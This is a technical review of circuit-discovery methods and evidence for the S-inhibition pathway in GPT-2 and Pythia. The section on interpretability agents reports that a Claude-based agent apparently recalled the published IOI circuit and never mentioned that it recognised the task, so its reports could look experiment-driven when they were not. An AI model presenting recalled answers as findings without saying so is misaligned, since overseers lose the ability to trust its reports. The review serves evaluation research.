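The estimates can be poor. When a small model was tested on completing Python documentation, a task where real patching was feasible, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. Some of the largest errors were overestimates for edges leaving the embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then applying ACDC to the remaining edges, which improved the match with the hand-made circuit on this task.

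Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed one cause of error. EAP measures the slope only at the normal prompt, where it may be flat. Their version, EAP-IG, borrows the method of integrated gradients and averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the normal prompt. With $x$ and $x'$ for the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

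$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

They use $m=5$. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which plain EAP cannot use. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with a third name, which lowers the mean logit difference from 3.80 to 0.03. They scored all edges in GPT-2 small by real patching, EAP and EAP-IG, built circuits of different sizes from each ranking, and ablated the remaining edges. As circuit size increased, circuits from real patching scores soon recovered more than 80% of the logit difference. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when $L$ was the logit difference, but EAP-IG did not have this shortfall when $L$ was KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues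 also compared their circuits with the hand-made one, but they too report precision and recall for the whole circuit and do not list the twelve edges.

### Why a gradient can miss a query edge

Query edges are especially vulnerable to flat slopes because they act through a softmax. Suppose a name mover attends only to "Mary" and the first "John", and let $d$ be its score on "Mary" minus its score on "John". Its attention to "Mary" and the slope of that attention are

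$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dd} = a(1-a)$$

The slope is largest at $a = 0.5$ and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. At $d = 6$, the head gives "Mary" 99.8% of its attention, and the slope is 0.0025. If corrupting an edge lowers $d$ by 8, to −2, attention to "Mary" falls to 12%, a drop of 0.88. The gradient estimate of this drop is $0.0025 \times 8 = 0.02$, which is about 45 times too small, so a search would probably discard the edge.

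Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) correct this in *AtP\**. They calculate the attention pattern that the corrupted query would produce, including the softmax, and use the gradient only for the later step from attention to output. This takes little extra compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model again. They apply the correction to a head's whole query or key, but one can do the same calculation with the change that a single edge makes to a query.

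The next table compares the estimates for this saturated head and a second head that starts with 59% of its attention on "Mary" and whose $d$ falls by 2. The EAP-IG calculation assumes that $d$ changes in equal steps.

| Method | Change in attention, saturated head | Change in attention, unsaturated head |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | −0.88 | −0.43 |
| EAP | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| Average of the slopes at both ends | −0.43 | −0.38 |
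| EAP-IG with five steps | −0.78 | −0.45 |
| AtP* | −0.88 | −0.43 |

EAP-IG recovers most of the effect in the saturated head because some of its five points lie where the curve is steep. Averaging the slopes at only the two ends recovers half of it. Hanna and colleagues found that this shortcut was about as good as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

It is unclear how often saturation hides the S-inhibition edges. The name movers' attention to IO averages 0.59, which is close to the steepest part of the curve, but a head's attention could still be close to 1 on many prompts. However, Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that saturation is not the main problem on IOI. If it were, EAP-IG should have produced a clearly better circuit than EAP with the same metric, but both levelled off at 60%. EAP-IG interpolates between prompts, though, not between queries. A mixture of two names' embeddings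 may count as a repeated name up to some point and then abruptly stop counting as one, so the five steps could miss the steep part.

Comparing the estimated and measured effects of the twelve edges would test the estimates directly. Hanna and colleagues had both sets of scores for IOI but report only how well they agree over all edges. Across tasks, EAP-IG's scores always correlated with the measured effects more strongly than EAP's did, with coefficients above 0.8. A correlation over 32,491 edges, most of them unimportant, can be high even if the estimates for these twelve have large errors.

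### Learning which parts to keep

A third kind of search treats the circuit as something to optimise. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from earlier work on pruning, gives every component a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and replaces its output with a mixture:

$$m\,z + (1-m)\,z'$$

Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together, setting as many as possible to 0 while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1. A coefficient $\lambda$ on the goal of setting numbers to 0 takes the place of ACDC's threshold.

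This search masks components rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues count an edge as found whenever the search keeps both of its ends. If it keeps head 8.10, duplicate token head 0.1 and the query of 9.9, the edges from both heads to that query count as found. Miller and colleagues point out that two components can each be important even though the edge between them is not. The method's IOI score is therefore evidence about which heads matter, but not about the twelve edges.

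Masking edges solves this problem. Miller and colleagues modified subnetwork probing to do this, and Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. On standard tasks in GPT-2 small, they report circuits that are as faithful as those from earlier searches but have less than half as many edges. The smaller size is a drawback when testing a claim about particular edges, because a search for the fewest edges that reproduce the output favors dropping edges whose effect others can supply. The weakest of the twelve edges, such as those from 7.3 or into 9.6, would probably be among those dropped.

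Learned masks should suffer less from saturation than EAP. When a mask on a query edge starts to fall, the softmax may be flat and the loss may hardly change. If the mask falls far enough, the head reaches the steep part of the curve, the loss rises, and gradient descent raises the mask again. But this flexibility also means that optimisation can find structure where there is none. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a small trained model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that could. Subnetwork probing still had some success, especially when it replaced activations with zeros.

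### Scoring a search against the hand-made circuit

Conmy and colleagues usually measure a search's success by the area under a curve (AUC). The curve plots, across all thresholds, the share of the reference circuit's edges that the search finds against the share of other edges that it wrongly includes. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. The table gives Conmy and colleagues' AUCs for IOI. The last column is for a gradient method that scores components instead of edges.

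| Metric and replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Component gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, ABC prompts | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference, ABC prompts | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence, zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference, zeros | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC is best in the first row and worst in the second, which differs only in the metric. With zero ablation and the logit difference, it does no better than chance. The choice of settings affects the score more than the choice of algorithm.

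Even a high AUC would be weak evidence that a search had found the S-inhibition pathway. Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-made circuit has 1,041 edges, most of which are there because it includes every connection between the circuit's heads and the MLPs. The pathway's twelve edges are just over 1% of the total, so a search could miss all twelve and still find 98.8% of the circuit's edges.

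The reference circuit also includes edges that nobody tested individually. Conmy and colleagues built it from Wang and colleagues' diagram by connecting every head in one class to every head in the next. A search scores lower for omitting the four edges into the query of head 9.6, although Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest that omitting them may be correct.

Hanna and colleagues give the clearest example of how overlap can mislead, since a circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because it lacks a few connections. The smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the heads in the hand-made IOI circuit recovered none of the model's logit difference. On another task, EAP left out the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and this omission caused much of the circuit's poor performance.

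Miller and colleagues showed that the reference circuit itself can be wrong for the search. They used compiled models, which are tiny transformers whose weights a program called Tracr generates from a known algorithm, so their true circuits are known. One model outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". ACDC had scored 0.68 on it when replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts, but a perfect 1 when replacing them with zeros.

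The discrepancy came from the edge between the input and the second-layer attention head. The model uses only the position information on this edge, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. Resample ablation replaces the signal with its value from another prompt, which changes nothing, so a search that uses this method correctly deletes the edge. A search that uses zero ablation correctly keeps the edge, because replacing the signal with zeros destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had compared the results of both searches with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation.

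When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resample ablation requires, ACDC and edge-level versions of the other two methods recovered it perfectly. They got the same result on a second compiled model, which reverses a list. They conclude that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only if researchers also specify the ablation.

For IOI, the same mismatch would affect edges that carry the same signal on the normal and corrupted prompts, such as the information that a name should come next. It should not affect the twelve edges if the corrupted prompts are ABC prompts, because these change the S-inhibition signal. If an experimenter instead replaced both names but kept their order, the position signal would be the same in both prompts, and a search could miss the edges because it would detect only the weaker token signal.

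For GPT-2 small, *MIB* measures how faithful circuits are over a range of sizes instead of comparing them with hand-made references. Gradient estimates and learned masks do best on this benchmark. However, a faithfulness score cannot confirm any particular edge, and repeating a search may not confirm one either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that the circuits EAP-IG selects vary considerably with the sample of prompts, their wording and the method's settings.

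A more informative score for the S-inhibition hypothesis would use only the 367 edges into the three name movers' queries. Researchers could rank these edges by each method and report where the twelve from S-inhibition heads fall, for both name orders and several corruptions. Patching all 367 edges directly would take minutes and would show which methods' estimates to trust.

### Tracing a signal through the attention weights

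Franco and Crovella's method asks which earlier outputs produce a head's attention score, and so avoids the softmax. It starts from the matrix $W_{QK}$ in the formula for attention scores. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple terms, each with a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ on the query side and a direction $v_k$ on the key side:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

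A term contributes only if the vector at the current position points along $u_k$ and the vector at the attended position points along $v_k$. In GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, a few terms often account for most of a head's score. Franco and Crovella discard the rest as background. They then project the outputs of earlier heads onto the directions in the terms they kept to find which heads supplied the signal, and repeat the procedure for those heads.

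For a name mover's query, this means calculating the $\delta$ from the first section one head at a time, using only the directions that the name mover relies on. A saturated softmax doesn't affect the result, because the calculation uses the scores before the softmax. The query and key sides stay separate, so researchers can trace either one. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to trace a circuit for a single prompt in one forward pass.

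The trace explains where a head attends but not whether its attention affects the answer. A head can receive a strong signal and copy something that later heads cancel. A large contribution to an attention score may also have no effect on attention, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the softmax unchanged. Tracing can find an edge that a gradient misses, and patching can then test whether that edge affects the output.

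### Language-model agents and memorised answers

The newest form of automation uses a language model as the researcher. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and tested it on six published circuit analyses, including IOI in GPT-2 small. They gave the agent 20 prompts and the circuit's heads, one head at a time, so it did not have to find the circuit. The agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments with activation patching, attention patterns and projections onto the vocabulary, and wrote a description of each head. Claude then grouped the heads by function, and another language model, GPT-5, compared the descriptions with the published ones.

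The agent's descriptions agreed fairly well with the human ones. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well. This suggests that the agent's answers may not have come from its experiments.

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 as the S-inhibition heads and said that they suppress attention to the repeated name. It also listed the three name movers correctly, but wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of recalling the circuit too. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from Wang and colleagues', so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed that it might have been recalling the published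 circuit.

To test whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up 70% of the mixture, and then fell substantially. They conclude that memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. This is reasonable, but the test cannot show that the agent would have reached the same answers without prior knowledge. A system that recalls the circuit and checks its memory against the data would also do worse once the data contradicted it. The stable performance up to 70% could come either from memory or from patterns that remained detectable despite the shuffling.

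Renumbering the heads within each layer would be an easy additional control. The model adds the heads' outputs together, so their order does not affect its computation. An agent relying on remembered numbers such as 8.10 would then pick the wrong heads, though it could still recognise the task and guess what kinds of heads to expect. Later language models have probably seen even more text about this circuit, so their agreement with Wang and colleagues is weak evidence for the original account.

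Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that does not depend on any published description. They swap the query and key weights of two heads, and separately their value and output weights, and record how much the model's predictions change. Swaps between heads with the same function should make little difference. By this measure, head 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to heads from other classes, and Wang and colleagues' classes are more coherent than random groups of the same heads (0.21 against −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1). This suggests that the three name movers respond to similar signals, as the S-inhibition account requires. The support is only indirect because the measure averages the two swaps, so similar copying could offset some difference in where the heads attend.

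## Other prompts, other models and training

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 small and from sentences in which exactly one name repeats. This leaves open whether the same four heads direct the name movers in GPT-2 small on other kinds of sentence, and whether other models develop a similar pathway. These questions are independent, because GPT-2 small could use the mechanism on many kinds of sentence even if other models lack it, and a mechanism found in many models could still be limited to sentences of this form.

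### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to design prompts that should mislead the model. Since the circuit detects repetition, they inserted a short sentence that repeats the IO name as well:

> Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to

As a control, they made the inserted sentence about John, so that his name occurs three times and Mary's once.

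| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | Share where S beats IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence does not by itself hurt performance, since the model does slightly better on the control prompts than on the originals. Repeating "Mary" reduces the logit difference by about two thirds.

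Wang and colleagues claimed that the circuit implements an algorithm that removes any repeated name and outputs the one that remains. When both names are repeated, the algorithm removes both, so a model that followed it would have to guess and would get about half of these prompts wrong. GPT-2 small gets more than three quarters of them right, which the algorithm does not explain.

The rule is only a summary, since no step in the circuit deletes names from a list. The S-inhibition heads copy information from the positions they attend to, so the outcome should depend on how they divide their attention at END between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Wang and colleagues noticed that the heads attend to both, but left the mechanism for later work.

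### How the four heads divide their attention

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using two kinds of prompt. DoubleIO prompts contain each name twice, like the example above. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about "Mary", so her name appears three times and John's twice. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each kind and compared the full model with Wang and colleagues' circuit, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. They later added edges to the circuit.

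| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit as share of model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated name | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 0.97 |

The full model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts is well above the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured on similar prompts, so the damage depends on the wording. Nainani and colleagues also report that the model predicts IO over S about 89% of the time. A logit difference of 2.12 gives IO that probability relative to S, so they probably converted the average logit difference rather than counting correct answers. The figure should not be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' error rate.

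The extra mentions hardly reduce the original circuit's performance, but only because of how the test ablates the model. In this circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads are active only at S2. The ablation replaces their output at the second "Mary" with an average, which removes the signal that "Mary" repeats. The S-inhibition heads then receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, while the full model still has to choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking.

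In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Of the other three S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9 attend predominantly to the second "John", and 8.10 also favours it. In the ablated circuit, 8.6 gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary". Three earlier heads (3.0, 5.5 and 5.9) also attend to the two repetitions about equally in the full model but favour the second "John" in the circuit.

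This explains the damage and the partial success. Most of the S-inhibition heads still direct the name movers away from "John", while head 8.6 also directs them partly away from "Mary". This doesn't explain why three of the heads favour S2. S2 is both the last name before END and the subject of the final clause, and either property might be the reason.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original path patching on the new prompts. The same name movers had the largest direct effects on the logits, and the same four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. This is the study's most important result for the pathway, because it comes from running the original test of the connections between heads on sentences where the stated algorithm fails.

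The circuit changes one step earlier, where the heads that detect repetition now influence the S-inhibition heads from the second "Mary" as well as from the second "John", with opposite effects on the answer. Adding ten edges for the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts to 1.62, or 77% of the full model's. Adding another ten for the third "Mary" gave 79% of the full model's on TripleIO prompts, so about a fifth of the model's preference is still unexplained in both cases.

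Nainani and colleagues report that the extended circuits share all their heads with the original, and that 92% and 85% of their edges come from it. The edge percentages follow from the procedure, which kept all 110 original edges in extended circuits of 120 and 130 edges. The path patching shows that the original heads still matter, but a search that could drop edges might have found less overlap.

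They also found that both the model and the extended circuit do better on DoubleIO prompts when IO is the first name in the sentence. They propose previous token head 2.2 as a place where the model selects between the names, because it attends much more to whichever name came first. However, the original account of the circuit suggests this should have the opposite effect. If "Mary" comes first and 2.2 attends more to it, the induction heads that depend on 2.2 should respond more strongly to the second "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads should then reduce the name movers' attention to the right answer. Head 2.2 may well attend more to the first name, but something else probably produces the advantage. Equalising its attention to the two names and rerunning the model would test this.

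### A repeated name inside a place name

Repeating the IO name doesn't always hurt performance this much. An informal experiment, posted online in August 2026 without peer review, put the extra mention in the name of a park. It used 128 matched pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, John and Mary went to "Mary Park" before John gave someone a drink, and in the other the park had a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". The repeated name lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt.

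The duplicate token heads responded to the repetition. They gave the earlier "Mary" a little over half of their attention from the "Mary" in the park's name, compared with almost none from "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". One did not change at all, and two others shifted noticeably towards the park's name but still attended more to "John" on average.

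After the duplicate token heads detect a repeated name, later heads must still carry that information to END. This fits the connections between heads in the original circuit, but not the rule about removing repeated names.

An extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 2.3 in Wang and colleagues' prompts and by 1.4 in Nainani and colleagues', where the name was the subject of its own sentence. The comparison is rough because the templates differ, but it suggests that the grammatical role of an extra name affects how much it lowers the logit difference. Distance from END is unlikely to explain the gap, because the "Mary" in "Mary Park" is at least as close to the end of the prompt as the one in "Mary was tired".

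The evidence for this interpretation is correlational. The experiment recorded attention and logits without patching anything, so it doesn't establish that the S-inhibition heads' preference for S2 protects the answer. Also, "Cedar" is not a personal name, so the small drop might come partly from adding any other person's name. A third version with "Anna Park" would separate the effect of adding a name from the effect of repetition.

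### The pathway in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, so heads with the same roles as those in GPT-2 small need not have the same numbers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeats the search backwards from the logits to find out whether GPT-2 medium has such heads. In the paper's example of a replacement prompt, the other name becomes the subject of the second clause, which reverses the position and token signals, whereas Wang and colleagues' ABC prompts remove them.

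Patching the paths to the logits identified a group of mover heads. Patching the paths to those heads' queries identified three inhibition heads, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (the paper gives the last as 13.14 in some places). The inhibition heads' values depended most on duplicate token and induction heads. This arrangement is the same as in GPT-2 small and was found with the same kind of test. The model preferred IO to S on all 1,000 prompts.

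The negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends to S2 and lowers the logit of S, which favors the right answer, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small work against it. Head 19.1 has the largest direct effect of any head on the logit difference. Its query depends mostly on heads other than the inhibition heads, so it does not simply receive the same signal as the name movers.

GPT-2 medium therefore avoids the repeated name both by redirecting the movers and by lowering that name's logit directly. This matters when claiming that another model has "suppression" heads, because a drop in the logit of S could come from either mechanism.

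### Supplying the inhibition signal in another task

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition heads can direct the movers in Colored Objects, a task without names. Each prompt gives one solved example, describes three new objects, such as a red cup, a blue pen and a black ball, and then asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

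Merullo and colleagues traced a circuit for this task too. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important for both, an overlap of 78%. But the inhibition heads are among the seven that differ, so the high overlap can hide the fact that only one of the circuits uses the pathway. In Colored Objects, the movers' queries depend mainly on three other heads, which attend to the object in the question and direct the movers towards its colour. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing.

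The inhibition heads are active during the colour task but don't help. They spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong, and replacing their output improved the logit difference by about 1–3%. To supply the signal the model lacked, Merullo and colleagues forced chosen heads to split their attention at END equally between the two wrong colours, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

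| Heads whose attention was set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The 93.7% figure measures whether later parts of GPT-2 medium respond to the inhibition signal when the signal concerns colours. It does not measure what the model could achieve unaided, because Merullo and colleagues had to know the right answer to decide which colours to suppress. The intervention caused no new mistakes. It also reduced the movers' attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased.

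Only the result from changing just the inhibition heads bears on the pathway. Merullo and colleagues changed these heads' whole output, which can reach the logits by many routes. Head 12.3 directly lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but the researchers judged this effect too small to explain the improvement. The direct effect also could not explain the change in where the movers attend, although part of the signal might pass through other heads before reaching the movers.

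The experiment suggests that the connection between inhibition and mover heads is general enough to work on colours, even though the model doesn't use it well there. This is stronger evidence of generality than a second sentence template would be, but it comes from GPT-2 medium. Nobody has shown that the four heads in GPT-2 small would have the same effect in this task. Merullo and colleagues chose the larger model partly because GPT-2 small performs the task poorly.

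### Pythia and the stability of roles

The two GPT-2 models share a basic design and were developed together, so their agreement is limited evidence that language models in general develop this pathway. Pythia, a separate family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training, is a more independent comparison. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues repeated the path patching in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and found one inhibition head, 6.6, acting on a mover head, 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, the inhibition head communicated mainly through a single component of its weights, and an induction head, 4.11, contributed strongly to that component.

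*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tests whether such roles persist as training continues. It classifies heads as name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and so on, using the same criteria at every checkpoint. It then measures the share of the effect at each of the circuit's three main levels that comes from heads with the expected roles. For the level before the S-inhibition heads, for example, it divides the absolute effect of the induction and duplicate token heads by the absolute effect of all heads. The three shares tend to stay constant over training, which the paper cites as evidence that the circuit is highly stable.

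Heads are classified anew at each checkpoint, so the result concerns roles rather than particular heads, and one head can take over from another without changing the share. A constant share also doesn't mean a constant effect, since the total may grow or shrink, and an absolute effect counts the same whether it helps or harms the right answer. The share can therefore stay constant while the heads become much better or worse at working together, and such changes occur early in training.

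### A period of worse-than-chance answers

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models prefer the repeated name early in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this preference peaks at step 2,000 of 143,000, when the model gives IO a higher logit than S on only 31.7% of prompts. The same early preference appears in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, and in nine more training runs of the 160-million-parameter model. The 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling during this period, so the preference doesn't reflect a general decline in performance.

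At this stage, the most probable next word in the 160-million-parameter model is neither name on almost 99% of prompts. The dip is therefore a difference between two unlikely answers, not a sign that the models actually complete the sentences with the wrong name. Researchers can still use it to examine how the model treats repetition before it can do the task.

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at S2 in layers 3 to 5. In the worked sentence, this would mean replacing the activations at the second "John" with those from a prompt with a third name there. The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the low point and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training, so the state at S2 changes from harmful to essential between those two points.

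This reversal doesn't prove that information about repetition was the harmful part. Random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effects, +0.92 and −4.13, so any disruption at S2 is enough to cause the reversal. Random replacements at S1, IO and the token after S1 also had large effects, but none of these effects changed sign.

*Detection Without Suppression*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, reports almost the same reversal and adds a test with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. During the dip, the probe classified the name as repeated or new from the activation at S2 with 99% accuracy, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. The obvious interpretation, reflected in the title, is that the model detects the repetition before it can use that information to suppress the wrong name.

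The probe's 99% accuracy is weaker support for this than it seems, because a probe was already about 89% accurate before any training, when the model's weights were random. Even with random weights, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the activation at S2, and a probe can use traces of that information that the model never uses. When Dahiya and Blondin removed a direction that encoded repetition at the low point, the model's answers got worse. The information was present, but this test provides no evidence that it caused the preference for S.

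A different experiment supports their own explanation. They selected 21 of the 160-million-parameter model's 144 heads, choosing ones whose removal helped the right answer, and tested them on new names and templates. Replacing these heads' outputs at END with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. They also replaced only the values that the heads read at S1 with values from a different name. The repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26, which shows that the heads copy whichever name is at S1.

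The model therefore copies names before it can reliably select the right one. This order fits the separate roles of name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

### The head that reverses the preference

To find out what ends the dip, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model that did the most damage when replaced by its average. Replacing this head, 8.9, lowered the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.79 to 1.13. At the low point of the dip, the same head gave S2 less than 1% of its attention at END and had almost no direct effect on the logit of S. Its attention to S2 rose to 85% a thousand steps later and was 93% by the end of training.

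They then copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, 35% of the improvement that full training produces. The same procedure closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the early models already compute much of the input the suppressing head needs, since a head with new weights could not otherwise reverse the preference.

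Head 8.9 attends from END to S2, as an S-inhibition head does, but its output also directly and strongly lowers the repeated name's logit, like that of head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium. Because head 8.9 comes before mover head 9.5, it could also change where 9.5 attends. Replacing the entire output of 8.9 cannot separate these two effects. The *Talking Heads* experiment gives more specific evidence for the pathway in Pythia, because it patches the path between heads 6.6 and 9.5.

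*Detection Without Suppression* uses the term S-inhibition heads and states that these heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers. This ratio comes from ablating heads, so it doesn't measure how much of the right name's logit each group writes. If backup heads take over the copying in Pythia as they do in GPT-2 small, the ratio would be large even if the name movers normally supply most of the answer. The ratio also includes the S-inhibition heads' effects through every route, not just through the name movers' queries.

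Dahiya and Blondin found the same order of development in two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1,500, replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt without the repetition improved the logit difference by 1.1 in one run and 1.5 in the other, while replacing the head that later became the suppressing head made almost no difference. By the end of training, both replacements did substantial harm. The suppressing head differed between the runs. Path patching from each run's suppressing head to its name movers' queries would show whether the two runs also share the S-inhibition mechanism.
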